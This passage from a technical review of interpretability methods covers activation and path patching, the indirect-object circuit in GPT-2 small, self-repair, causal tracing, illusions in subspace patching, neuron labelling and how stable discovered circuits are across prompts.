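scores = torch.zeros(12, 15)
for layer in range(12):
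    name = f"blocks.{layer}.hook_resid_post"
    for pos in range(15):
        def patch(x, hook):
            x[:, pos] = clean[name][:, pos]
            return x
        logits = model.run_with_hooks(corrupted_prompt,
                                      fwd_hooks=[(name, patch)])
        diff = logits[0, -1, mary] - logits[0, -1, john]
        scores[layer, pos] = (diff + 3.5) / 7
```

The result is a 12-by-15 map, usually drawn as a heatmap. We can work out much of it in advance. GPT-2's heads can't attend to later positions, so every position before the changed name has the same activations in both runs. Patching those positions has no effect, so columns 0 to 9 are zero and the researcher could have skipped 120 of the 180 runs. After the last layer, only the stream at position 14 affects the prediction, so the last row is 1 at that position and 0 elsewhere.

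The other cells show the information moving. In early layers, the high scores are at position 10, where the prompts differ. In late layers, they are at position 14, where the model makes its prediction. The heads that carry the signal between these positions are in layers 7 and 8, so the high scores should change columns around there.

Patching all 15 positions of a layer at once is a useful check on the code. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that this changes the output exactly as much as swapping the whole prompt, because the later layers receive no other input. If the score differs from 1 by more than rounding error, the code has a bug.

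### From heads to paths

The map shows when the information moves but not which attention heads move it. Finding them by patching the output of one head at a time takes 144 runs, or 720 if the researcher tests the last five positions separately.

A head's score still mixes two kinds of effect. The head may write "Mary" into the stream for the unembedding to read, or it may tell a later head where to look. Wang and colleagues separated these with path patching, which changes what one component sends to another and leaves its other connections alone:

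1. Run the original prompt and a second prompt, and save the output of every head.
2. Run the original prompt again with the chosen head's output taken from the second prompt. Hold all other heads at their original values, and record what the receiving component would now read.
3. Run the original prompt once more with only the receiver's input changed to the recorded value. Everything after the receiver runs normally.

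If the receiver is the final set of logits, the second run is enough to measure the effect. Wang and colleagues used a second prompt with three unrelated names, so a large drop in the logit difference meant that the path was important.

### The circuit for indirect objects

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits. They first looked for heads that directly affect the output, then for heads that affect those heads' queries, and so on. The list below gives the main groups they found, in the order the model uses them.

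| Heads | Where they act | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | "went" | Copy information about the first "John" to the next token |
| Duplicate-token heads | The second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and signal the repeat |
| Induction heads | The second "John" | Attend to "went" and send a similar signal |
| S-inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10) | The final "to" | Read the signal and steer later heads away from "John" |
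| Name movers (9.6, 9.9, 10.0) | The final "to" | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name movers (10.7, 11.10) | The final "to" | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers (eight heads) | The final "to" | Copy the name if the name movers are missing |

The S in "S-inhibition" stands for the subject, John. These heads could steer the name movers away from the name "John" or from the place where it first appeared. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues patched the duplicate-token and induction heads with outputs from other sentences. Outputs from sentences with the same names in different positions caused at least 88% of the drop that comes from patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. Outputs from sentences with different names in the same positions caused less than 8%. The signal from these heads therefore mostly indicates a position.

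The circuit on its own achieved 87% of the model's logit difference, but a smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads did about as well, so a high score doesn't show that a circuit is complete. Wang and colleagues therefore tested completeness by removing the same heads from both the circuit and the full model and checking whether the two still performed alike. They did when the removed heads were a random set or a whole group. But a search for the worst case found sets of heads whose removal left a gap of up to 3.09 between the two, nearly as large as the full model's original logit difference of 3.56. The circuit is therefore missing something, and the sets that produce the largest gaps follow no obvious pattern.

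If the model avoids whichever name appears twice, as the circuit suggests, repeating "Mary" as well as "John" should cause more errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle raised the rate at which GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name from 0.7% to 23%. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the extra sentence itself was not the cause.

### What the user's choices do

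In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) tested how much the results depend on details that papers often treat as minor. On the Mary-and-John task, they found only one of the three name movers when they changed the second "John" and patched single heads. When they changed the first "John" and "Mary" instead, almost every version of the method found all three. They suggest that each choice of token traces different information, so it is worth trying several.

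**Noise or a matched prompt.** A researcher can corrupt a prompt by adding random noise to the embeddings of its key tokens instead of writing a second, matched prompt. This avoids having to match token counts, but it can put the model into states it never reaches on real text. On clean prompts, the name movers put 0.58 of their attention on "Mary". With noise on the second "John", they put 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. Restoring the S-inhibition heads then recovered only 49% of the logit difference, compared with all of it when using a matched prompt.

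Noise can also make a result look sharper. On prompts like "The Eiffel Tower is in", noise produced a clear peak around layer 16 of GPT-2 XL, while matched prompts, which swap in another landmark, gave a peak two to five times lower. On some arithmetic tasks, however, matched prompts gave the sharper result. Zhang and Nanda recommend matched prompts wherever possible.

Measuring a patch's effect by probability instead of logit difference can hide heads that work against the right answer. In the corrupted run, the average probability of "Mary" was only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. Head 11.10 lowered it by 0.022, which was too little to stand out. The head was easy to detect with the logit difference, which has no floor.

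The example above restores a clean activation in a corrupted run. The reverse removes a clean activation by copying a corrupted one into a clean run, which tests whether the model needs that site. The two tests can give different results. If either of two heads can supply the signal on its own, restoring one brings back the answer, but removing one has no effect because the other still works. If the model needs both heads, restoring one does nothing and removing one breaks the answer. A researcher who tries only one direction can therefore miss a head.

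**Zero, mean or swapped values.** A removal also needs a replacement value. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put the common options on one scale. Let $a$ be a component's activation on a prompt, $a'$ its activation on the matched prompt, and $m$ the midpoint between them. Replacing the activation with $v$ then gives a dose of

$$\lambda=\frac{v-m}{a-m}.$$

A dose of 1 changes nothing, 0 removes the difference between the prompts, and −1 is a full swap. Suppose the activation is $a = 3$ on the original prompt and $a' = 1$ on the matched prompt. Zeroing the activation gives a dose of −2, well past a swap. If $a'$ is 2.8 instead, zeroing gives −29. Replacing the activation with an average value of 2.2 gives 0.2 in the first case and −7 in the second. The same intervention can therefore be mild on one prompt and extreme on another. Of the three methods, only swapping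 in the matched prompt's activation has a fixed dose, −1.

Some studies patch a window of several neighbouring layers together because patching a single layer has little effect. Zhang and Nanda compared this with patching the same MLP layers one at a time and adding up the effects. Windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers gave peak effects 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times higher than the sums. The layers may have a combined effect that none has alone, so the result describes the whole window rather than its middle layer.

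### Estimating many patches from one gradient

A full sweep over a large model can take tens of thousands of runs. Attribution patching estimates all of the effects from one clean run, one corrupted run and one backward pass:

$$L(\text{patched})-L(\text{corrupted})\approx(a_{\text{clean}}-a_{\text{corrupted}})\cdot\frac{\partial L}{\partial a}$$

The gradient is the slope of the output at the corrupted activation. Multiplying it by the change in the activation gives the correct change in the output if the output follows a straight line between the two activations. The output often doesn't follow a straight line, especially where a softmax is involved.

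Suppose an attention head chooses between two tokens. The correct token's score is 6 below the other's in the corrupted run and 6 above it in the clean run, so its attention weight rises from 0.0025 to 0.9975. The slope at the corrupted end is about 0.0025, and multiplying it by the change of 12 gives an estimated increase of 0.03, while the actual increase is 0.995. Using the midpoint slope of 0.25 is no better here, because it gives an estimate of 3. Methods based on integrated gradients average the slope over many points between the two runs, which gives the correct answer but requires a backward pass for each point.

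The approximation can still be good enough to find the right region. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared gradient estimates with patching in two models that generate text by filling in masked tokens. The rank correlations across layers were 0.90 and 0.98. Both measures covered windows of ten layers, though, so errors at single layers could average out. A sensible compromise is to use gradients to shortlist sites and then patch them.

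### When other heads compensate

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup name movers by accident. They removed all three name movers to check that they had not missed any, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. They guessed that the backups came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network and so encourages redundancy. But in *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that one attention layer can compensate for the loss of another even in models trained without dropout.

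Researchers call this behaviour self-repair. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), by Rushing and Nanda, was for some time the most systematic study of it. According to Ahmad and colleagues' summary, the study found that the normalisation step and a few neurons that oppose an earlier head each produced part of the effect, and that the process was too noisy to have a single explanation.

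In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) look for backup heads by measuring the effect of removing each head, first from the intact model and then after taking out the name movers. They rank heads by how much the effect grows. They score the ranking by the chance that a real backup ranks above another head, so guessing gives 0.5. Their method scored 0.941 on the eight known backups.

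Three gradient methods scored between 0.58 and 0.67 on the same task. Actually removing each head, with the name movers left in place, scored only 0.60, so the gradient approximation was not the main problem. Gong and colleagues then computed a gradient score with and without the name movers, and the comparison between the two scored 0.938. No method that uses only the intact model can recognise a head as a backup if that head does almost nothing in the intact model.

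Ahmad and colleagues question whether the backups are reacting at all. They studied how four models judge statements true or false, and gave the one or two neurons that matter most a series of doses on the scale above. The contribution of a later component $r$ usually followed a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda)=\text{own}_r+\gamma_r\lambda$$

Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later components, and 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of these, so they helped more as the main signal weakened. Ahmad and colleagues argue that such a component is a counterweight that is always connected to the main signal, and that removing the signal only releases it. On the Mary-and-John task, seven of the ten testable heads followed the rule, all with negative slopes.

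The two accounts can be reconciled. Suppose a head has an own contribution of 0.5 and a slope of −0.5. In the intact model, where the dose is 1, it contributes nothing, so Gong and colleagues would call it dormant. At a dose of 0 it contributes 0.5, and after a full swap, a dose of −1, it contributes 1. Its contribution follows the same straight line throughout, so the head has not switched on. However, this linear relationship holds only for doses between −1 and 1, and zeroing an activation can go far outside that range.

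Other results suggest that self-repair has more than one source. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten heads that retrieve information in Pythia-410M, one after another. The backup heads contributed more, while the heads that suppress copied words weakened until they had almost no effect. But cutting only the direct connection from the removed heads to the backup heads did not make the backup heads respond, so the signal that triggers them must have reached them indirectly.

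In larger models, layers may also offset each other's contributions when nothing has been removed. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tends to undo part of the previous layer's contribution, with an average cosine of about −0.2 between the two. When they doubled a layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed it, the next layer often added a contribution in the same direction as the one removed. GPT-2 does not show this pattern, so researchers may need to be even more cautious when ablating whole layers in newer models than the GPT-2 work suggests.

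### Finding a fact and editing it

If patching finds where a model handles a fact, that seems a natural place to edit it. In 2022, Meng and colleagues used a method called causal tracing on prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in". They added noise to the subject's tokens, then restored the original activations at different sites to see which brought back "Paris". Restoring MLP layers around the early middle of the network, at the subject's last token, had the largest effect. Their editing method, ROME, changes the weights of a single MLP layer, which causal tracing was meant to help choose.

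In 2023, Hase and colleagues tested this and found that the layer causal tracing identifies is largely unrelated to the layer where editing works best. One reason is that the two experiments measure different things. Tracing identifies the activations the model relies on to recall "Paris". An edit only has to make the model output "Rome", and it can insert the new answer anywhere that later layers will still use it. The traced location was also less precise than it looked, because Meng and colleagues had used both noise and windows of layers, which Zhang and Nanda found can exaggerate a peak.

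Later work has not shown that tracing scores generally predict which layers are best to edit. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, the layers with the highest tracing scores were also the best to edit in one model, LLaDA, with a rank correlation of 0.98. In another model, Dream, the correlation was 0.33 because editing worked over a much wider range of layers. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports that rephrasing a prompt about the Eiffel Tower moved the traced layer from 16 to 12 or 20, so the choice of a single layer may depend on the wording.

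One reply is that the search was too coarse. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) selects individual neurons instead of a layer. It argues that causal tracing focuses too much on the subject of a fact and too little on the relation, so an edit to one fact about a subject also changes answers to other questions about it. On GPT-J and two Llama models, its neuron-level edits left unrelated facts unchanged considerably more often than ROME. This doesn't show that the model stores the fact in the chosen neurons, because a small edit may do less damage wherever it is made.

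### Patching a single direction

A head or a layer usually carries several kinds of information at once, so patching all of it may change more than the researcher intended. A narrower option is to patch one direction $d$ of length 1 and leave the rest of the activation alone:

$$h_{\text{new}}=h+\big((h'-h)\cdot d\big)\,d$$

Here $h$ is the activation in the current run and $h'$ is the one from the other run. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) points out that patching one neuron is a special case, where the direction $d$ is that neuron's axis. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains $d$ until the patch changes the output in the desired way.

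In 2023, Makelov and colleagues argued that changing a chosen component can succeed for the wrong reason. Their toy network copies its input $x$ into two of its three hidden units, giving $(x, 0, x)$, and then outputs twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit has no effect on the output, and the second could have one but is always 0, so the output comes entirely from the third.

Suppose the current input is 1 and the other input is 5, so the hidden states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Patching along $(1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$ gives a new state of (3, 2, 1). The output is $2\times2+1=5$, as if the patch had transferred the input. Yet the third unit, which determines the output in every normal run, has not changed. The patch used variation in the first unit to activate the second.

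They reported something similar on the Mary-and-John task. Patching one learned direction in an MLP layer of GPT-2 small reduced the logit difference by 46.7%, but patching the whole layer increased it by 8%. They called such results illusions. According to *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025), they advised patching directions at bottlenecks such as the residual stream, where illusions are less likely.

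In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who had helped develop DAS, objected to both Makelov et al.'s definition of an illusion and their evidence. The test for an illusion splits the direction into a part that doesn't affect the output of the next weights and a part that does. If patching the second part alone has a much smaller effect than patching the whole direction, the direction counts as illusory. Wu and colleagues applied this test to the third unit of the toy network, which everyone agrees is the right answer. Patching it gives an output of 5, but patching only the second part gives 1.8, so the test rejects the correct explanation too.

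The MLP directions changed the model's answer to the intended one at most 4.2% of the time, which Wu and colleagues regard as a failure to find anything. This is compatible with the 46.7% figure, because nearly halving a lead seldom reverses it. Their criticism of the test is convincing, but it doesn't make the first patch a good account of how the toy network works. The second unit's effect is a fact about the network's causal structure, as they would say, but it shows what the network could do rather than what it does on any input.

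Rejecting patches that create unnatural states doesn't work in the toy network, because patching the correct unit also produces a state that no input can produce, (1, 0, 5). Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, found the same problem in real models. They added hidden pathways to four language models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5-7B. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt but could activate when a patch pushed the model into an unusual state. Liu and Chen then switched the pathways off to see which patches had depended on them. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", the patches that succeeded through a hidden pathway were, if anything, closer to natural activations than the others.

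Liu and Chen got better results by looking further along the network. They limited every later neuron to the range of values it takes in normal runs with the same answer, then measured how much of the patch's effect disappeared. This identified most of the false successes when the hidden pathway drove neurons outside their usual range, but it was unreliable when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination of values was unusual.

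Tanyel and Ayvaz compare patching the learned direction with patching the whole activation at the same site, which requires no training. If we split an activation into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching the parts add up approximately to the effect of patching the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposing effect. On film reviews in Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching a direction just before the output, trained with the usual DAS objective, moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input did. Training the direction to match the effect of the full replacement, instead of rewarding ever larger effects, removed most of the excess.

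Inside the network, DAS also found effects at thousands of sites where patching the whole activation had no detectable effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting the DAS and whole-activation effects side by side and not treating any excess from DAS as evidence about the site. This comparison identifies the MLP direction from the Mary-and-John task as misleading, but not the misleading direction in the toy example, whose effect exactly matches that of the whole activation.

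Researchers still don't know how often hidden pathways mislead them in practice. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with planted pathways that drove neurons outside their normal range, 81% to 100% of its successes on the "he" or "she" task relied mainly on those pathways, so the training does find them when they exist. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful patches depended on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did on a grammar task, but only when Liu and Chen prevented DAS from using the directions most likely to carry the real signal.

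## How the choice of inputs changes the answer

The choice of prompts can make a localised query misleading even when it selects the right site and uses a sound operation, as happened with head 10.7 on the sentences about Mary and John. The input set is therefore part of the query, just as the layer and token position are.

### One BERT neuron on four datasets

A common way to label a neuron is to run many texts through the model and read the few that activate the neuron most. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tried this with 624,712 sentences from four sources: questions from Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. For each sentence, they recorded the 768 coordinates of BERT's final-layer output at the special token that starts every input, and they called each coordinate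 a neuron.

Neuron 221 looked easy to interpret within each of three datasets, but the inputs that activated it most followed a different pattern in each one. In the Quora dataset, they were questions about the meaning of a song. In the question-answering dataset, they were passages that described events and began with a date. In the novels, they were passages where a character took something out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. A researcher with only one of these datasets could have been confident in any of three labels, depending on which dataset it was.

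To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues showed annotators sets of ten sentences. Each set contained the top ten for a neuron, the top ten for a random direction in the same space, or ten sentences chosen at random. Two annotators judged each set. They knew which dataset the sentences came from but not which kind of set it was.

| Sentences shown | Number judged | Both found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
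|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Ten random sentences | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

The patterns were fairly strong, with almost seven of the ten sentences fitting on average. But they changed with the dataset, and each neuron averaged 2.5 different patterns across the four datasets. Random directions have no special role in the model, yet their top sentences looked as meaningful as those of the neurons, so a clear theme in the top ten is weak evidence that a direction represents anything.

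### Why the pattern changed

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to the datasets, which occupy different regions of BERT's activation space. A linear classifier could usually identify which dataset a sentence came from. Within each region, similar sentences lie close together, so the sentences furthest along any direction are likely to be close to each other and have something in common. Similarly, the ten northernmost towns in France have a lot in common, as do the ten northernmost in Brazil, but neither group shows what "north" means.

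Human judgement added to the problem, as one annotator found an average of 0.56 patterns per set and another found 1.6. A few unusual sentences also appeared in many of the top tens. The 1% of Quora questions furthest from the rest filled 48% of the top-ten places, but the illusion remained when the researchers removed them, and even when they removed the furthest 10%.

Some directions did have a meaning that held in all four datasets. The researchers sorted sentences into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether a word became steadily more or less frequent from one group to the next. Within a single dataset, this happened for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs, compared with 1.7% by chance. It happened in all four datasets for 1.9% of pairs, compared with less than one in ten million by chance. Fewer than one in ten of the associations in any one dataset held in all four, although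 most also appeared in at least one other.

These "neurons" are coordinates of the residual stream, which later layers multiply by their own matrices, so there is little reason to expect any single coordinate to have a meaning. The hidden units of an MLP block are different because the block applies its nonlinear function to each one separately. Recent work on neurons mostly concerns these hidden units.

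### Looking beyond the strongest activations

Reading only the top inputs has another weakness, which would exist even with a perfect dataset. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, illustrate it with six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Suppose a neuron activates on the dogs and the cat. We can score a description of this neuron in three ways:

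| Description | Share of activating pictures that fit it | Share of fitting pictures that activate the neuron | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The Jaccard index of two sets is the number of items in both divided by the number in at least one. Three pictures both show an animal and activate the neuron, and all six do at least one of these, so "animal" scores 3/6. A researcher who looks only at the activating inputs measures the first column, where "animal" and "pet" both get a perfect score.

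Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 measures by making correct descriptions too narrow or too broad. A reliable measure should give a lower score in both cases. Only five did: the Jaccard index, the F1 score, Pearson correlation, cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve. A popular shortcut, which mixes top-activating inputs with random ones, failed the test.

For neuron 221, a better test of "begins with a date" would include sentences that begin with a date but don't activate the neuron. But no measure can make up for missing inputs. If a collection of Wikipedia passages contains no questions about songs, a description can score perfectly on it and still miss how the neuron responds to them.

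### Judging neurons by what they write

A neuron may do the same thing on inputs that look unrelated. An MLP neuron always adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream, so a researcher can decode that vector instead of looking for a theme in the inputs. Shone and Dunlap (2026) did this with the J-lens in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*.

One neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct pushes the output toward "John" both on a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel. Someone who tested the neuron only on computer security prompts would probably label it differently from someone who tested it only on religious ones. An automatically generated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention John.

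In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This figure covers single occasions, so a neuron could still contribute different concepts in different contexts, for instance when its activation is negative and it subtracts its vector. Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the model.

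Their follow-up, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), tested whether these meanings carry over to new text by using neurons chosen without labelled examples to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled data.

At the company Goodfire, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, grouped each neuron's activations by their role in the model's computation, meaning which earlier neurons caused them and which later neurons used them. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, most neurons had only one role or one that far outweighed the others. AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron, and the researchers tested the descriptions in several ways:

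- A judge model used the description to distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text, with 95% accuracy.
- Activations simulated from the description restored 73% of the performance that could be restored after ablating the neuron.
- The agents wrote text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The 95% figure comes from the least demanding of these tests because it uses random text for comparison. If a neuron responds to Colorado, the description "US states" would also score well, since few random passages mention any state. The simulation is a stricter test because it has to predict the activation at each token.

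Tigges and colleagues also found that weak activations matter little. Removing the weakest 92.2% on each pass through the model increased its loss, a measure of prediction error, by only 2.9%. This partly justifies studying strong activations, but the result comes from one model with an unusual structure, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many MLP blocks, and the researchers removed no activations from one block that every token uses.

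inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% increase in loss. The smallest Gemma 3 model had to keep 37.9% of its neurons on each token and the largest 21.5%, compared with 7.8% in Goodfire's test. The share fell as models grew, but the number of neurons rose, by about twenty times from the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest. A researcher who ignores weak activations would therefore miss more in these models.

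Other recent work also favours neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as the features of sparse autoencoders, which are dictionaries trained to separate concepts. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues, as a working hypothesis, that researchers misread the classic examples of neurons with several unrelated roles. If both are right, a neuron's role is often more stable than the inputs that activate it most strongly suggest. They don't overturn the BERT result, which concerned coordinates of the residual stream. Researchers also still need varied inputs to find out when a neuron activates.

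### How much a circuit depends on its prompts

Most automatic methods for finding circuits score every connection on each prompt, average the scores over the dataset, and keep the connections with the highest averages. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) measured how much the result varies at each stage.

Patching each connection in GPT-2 small separately on every prompt gives the connection's exact effect on that prompt. The effect of the same connection varied between prompts, with a standard deviation often close to half its average. With the faster gradient estimates that most circuit methods use, the standard deviation was often larger than the average.

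Averaging over many prompts reduces this noise, but choosing which connections to keep can amplify what remains. Suppose a connection has an average effect of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.10. Over 100 prompts, the standard error of the average is only $0.10/\sqrt{100}=0.01$. But if a dozen connections have averages between 0.19 and 0.21 and the cut-off is 0.20, another 100 prompts could easily change which of them are kept.

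Méloux and colleagues measured the size of this effect by making 100 bootstrap samples of each dataset and searching for the circuit again with each one. For each sample, they drew prompts at random and put each one back before drawing the next, so some prompts appeared several times and others not at all. In separate tests, they generated new prompts or paraphrased the old ones.

Their three tasks were the Mary-and-John task, subject-verb agreement, and Greater-Than, in which the model completes "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year. They compared every pair of circuits using the Jaccard index. Two circuits of ten connections each that share five have an index of 5/15, or 0.33, because together they contain 15 distinct connections. The error in the table is the fraction of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's.

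| Task and model | Resampled: overlap / error | New prompts: overlap / error | Paraphrased: overlap / error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, GPT-2 small | 0.67 / 0.11 | 0.88 / 0.03 | 0.89 / 0.01 |
| Mary and John, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 / 0.66 | 0.86 / 0.15 | 0.88 / 0.16 |
| Mary and John, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 / 0.69 | 0.76 / 0.22 | 0.74 / 0.18 |
| Greater-Than, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 / 0.21 | 0.74 / 0.24 | 0.64 / 0.22 |
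| Greater-Than, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 / 0.21 | 0.51 / 0.18 | 0.85 / 0.17 |
| Agreement, GPT-2 small | 1.00 / 0.08 | 1.00 / 0.06 | – |
| Agreement, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 / 0.80 | 0.80 / 0.77 | – |
| Agreement, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 / 0.75 | 0.77 / 0.74 | – |

The average overlap and error were 0.561 and 0.440 for resampled prompts, 0.790 and 0.300 for new prompts, and 0.799 and 0.150 for paraphrases. But the paraphrase figures leave out the agreement task, which had the highest errors.

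The perfect overlap for GPT-2 small means little because its circuit for agreement had only one connection. At the other extreme, the standard Llama circuits for the Mary-and-John task had seven connections, and under resampling they gave a different answer from the full model on about two thirds of prompts. These circuits were poor explanations to begin with, so their instability is not surprising.

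New prompts gave more consistent circuits than resampled ones, which is also odd, because new samples of the same size from the same source should vary about as much as bootstrap samples. On the Mary-and-John task, the error of the Llama-3.2-1B circuits also fell from 0.66 to 0.15, so the datasets probably differed in some other way. The table is good evidence that circuits can change a lot, but not that rewording prompts matters less than resampling them.

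Changing the search settings could matter even more. For Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on Greater-Than, one combination of settings gave a circuit of 28 connections and another gave a circuit of 10, and the two shared only three connections. Their errors were 0.19 and 0.20, so performance gave almost no reason to prefer either one. The result also depended on how much noise the researchers used to corrupt the prompts.

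The circuits seem to share a common core. Together, 330 circuits for Greater-Than in GPT-2 small, found with many different settings, contained only 464 of the model's 32,491 connections. Of these, 94 were in at least 30% of the circuits, and the most frequent was in 91.5%. The Jaccard index counts every connection equally, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that a measure weighted by importance might reveal a stable core with a changing periphery.

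They recommend reporting the average overlap across at least 100 bootstrap samples, and tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. In the table, only the circuit with a single connection reaches this level under resampling.

### Circuits with a stability guarantee

Resampling can also help build the circuit. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, use the following procedure, which works with any circuit-finding method:

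1. Delete each example from the dataset with probability $p$.
2. Search for a circuit using the examples that remain.
3. Repeat this many times, usually 1,000, and count how often each component appears.
4. Include a component if the evidence shows that its share of the votes is above a threshold $\tau$, exclude it if the share of votes against it is above $\tau$, and otherwise abstain.

The final circuit leaves out every component on which the procedure abstains. In return, the researcher gets a stability radius, the number of examples that someone could add, remove or replace without reversing any of the decisions:

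$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p}\right\rfloor$$

With a threshold of 0.95 and a deletion probability of 0.9, the fraction is 5.67, so the radius is 5 edits.

If someone replaces five prompts, the chance that a given run deletes all five is $0.9^5$, or 0.59, and in those runs the replacement makes no difference. The edits can therefore change the result in at most 41% of runs. A component with 95% of the votes would still have at least 54%, which is a majority. With six edits, its share could fall to 48%.

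In this calculation, a component whose share falls from 95% to 54% keeps its majority but drops below the threshold, so running the whole procedure on the edited dataset could lead to an abstention. The proof establishes only that the majority vote stays the same within the radius, although *Certified Circuits* states that the circuit itself does.

The certificate covers a small number of edits to the dataset, but not rewording the whole dataset or changing the search settings. It also does not guarantee that the circuit is faithful, because a faulty method that selected the same connections regardless of the prompts would receive a perfect certificate.

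A large radius can also mean that most votes come from circuits found using a single prompt. In the language experiments, the researchers used 100 prompts to find each circuit and deletion probabilities of up to 0.99, which gave radii of up to 59. At 0.99, a run keeps one prompt on average, and about 37% of random deletions would leave none.

Anani and colleagues also tested how well circuits transfer to altered prompts. In the altered Mary-and-John sentences, for example, one person looks around the school and the other talks about a snack before the gift is mentioned. In GPT-2 small, they compared the certified circuits with ordinary circuits found by the same search method. On prompts like the originals, both kinds reached 100% accuracy. The sizes below are the percentage of the model's connections each circuit needed to reach its best accuracy.

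| Task | Size on similar prompts, ordinary / certified | Size on altered prompts, ordinary / certified | Accuracy on altered prompts, ordinary / certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | 30.0 / 12.9 | 80.0 / 48.7 | 99% / 100% |
| Harder version | 20.0 / 12.5 | 30.0 / 29.7 | 85% / 91% |
| Greater-Than | 4.0 / 1.0 | 4.0 / 0.8 | 100% / 100% |

The certified circuits were smaller and at least as accurate. But on the Mary-and-John task, the best certified circuit for altered prompts was almost four times as large as the one for prompts like the originals, so the best circuit depended on the prompts. The researchers also picked the best result from nine combinations of threshold and deletion probability for each task, which gave the certified method more chances to do well.

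On the harder version of the task, the full model's accuracy was 79%. A circuit that scores 91% outperforms the model, so it is not a fully faithful account of what the model does.

The image results have a similar problem. On a set of photographs chosen to fool image classifiers, the full model was right 7% of the time, ordinary circuits 60% and certified circuits 94%. Each circuit was for one type of object, such as a crocodile, and the researchers tested it only on images of that object. A crocodile circuit that labeled every image a crocodile would therefore have scored 100%. The pictures that activate individual components are better evidence. For digital watches, the certified circuit kept components that respond to watch faces and dropped some that respond to hands and wrists.

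### What averaging over positions hides

Adding up a connection's effects over all token positions can hide an important connection, because positive and negative effects cancel. Suppose one connection raises the logit difference by 1.0 at the second "John" and lowers it by 0.9 at the final "to", for a total of 0.1. Another connection that raises the difference by 0.02 at each of 15 positions has a total of 0.3, so it ranks higher even though its effect at each position is small.

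Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) found in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* that both parts of this example matter on the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small. They ranked the model's connections with and without letting positive and negative scores cancel across positions, and 17.1% of the top 1% changed, compared with only 3.9% when they used a different sample of prompts. Ranking connections by their largest effect at any position instead of their total effect changed 17.5% of the top 1%.

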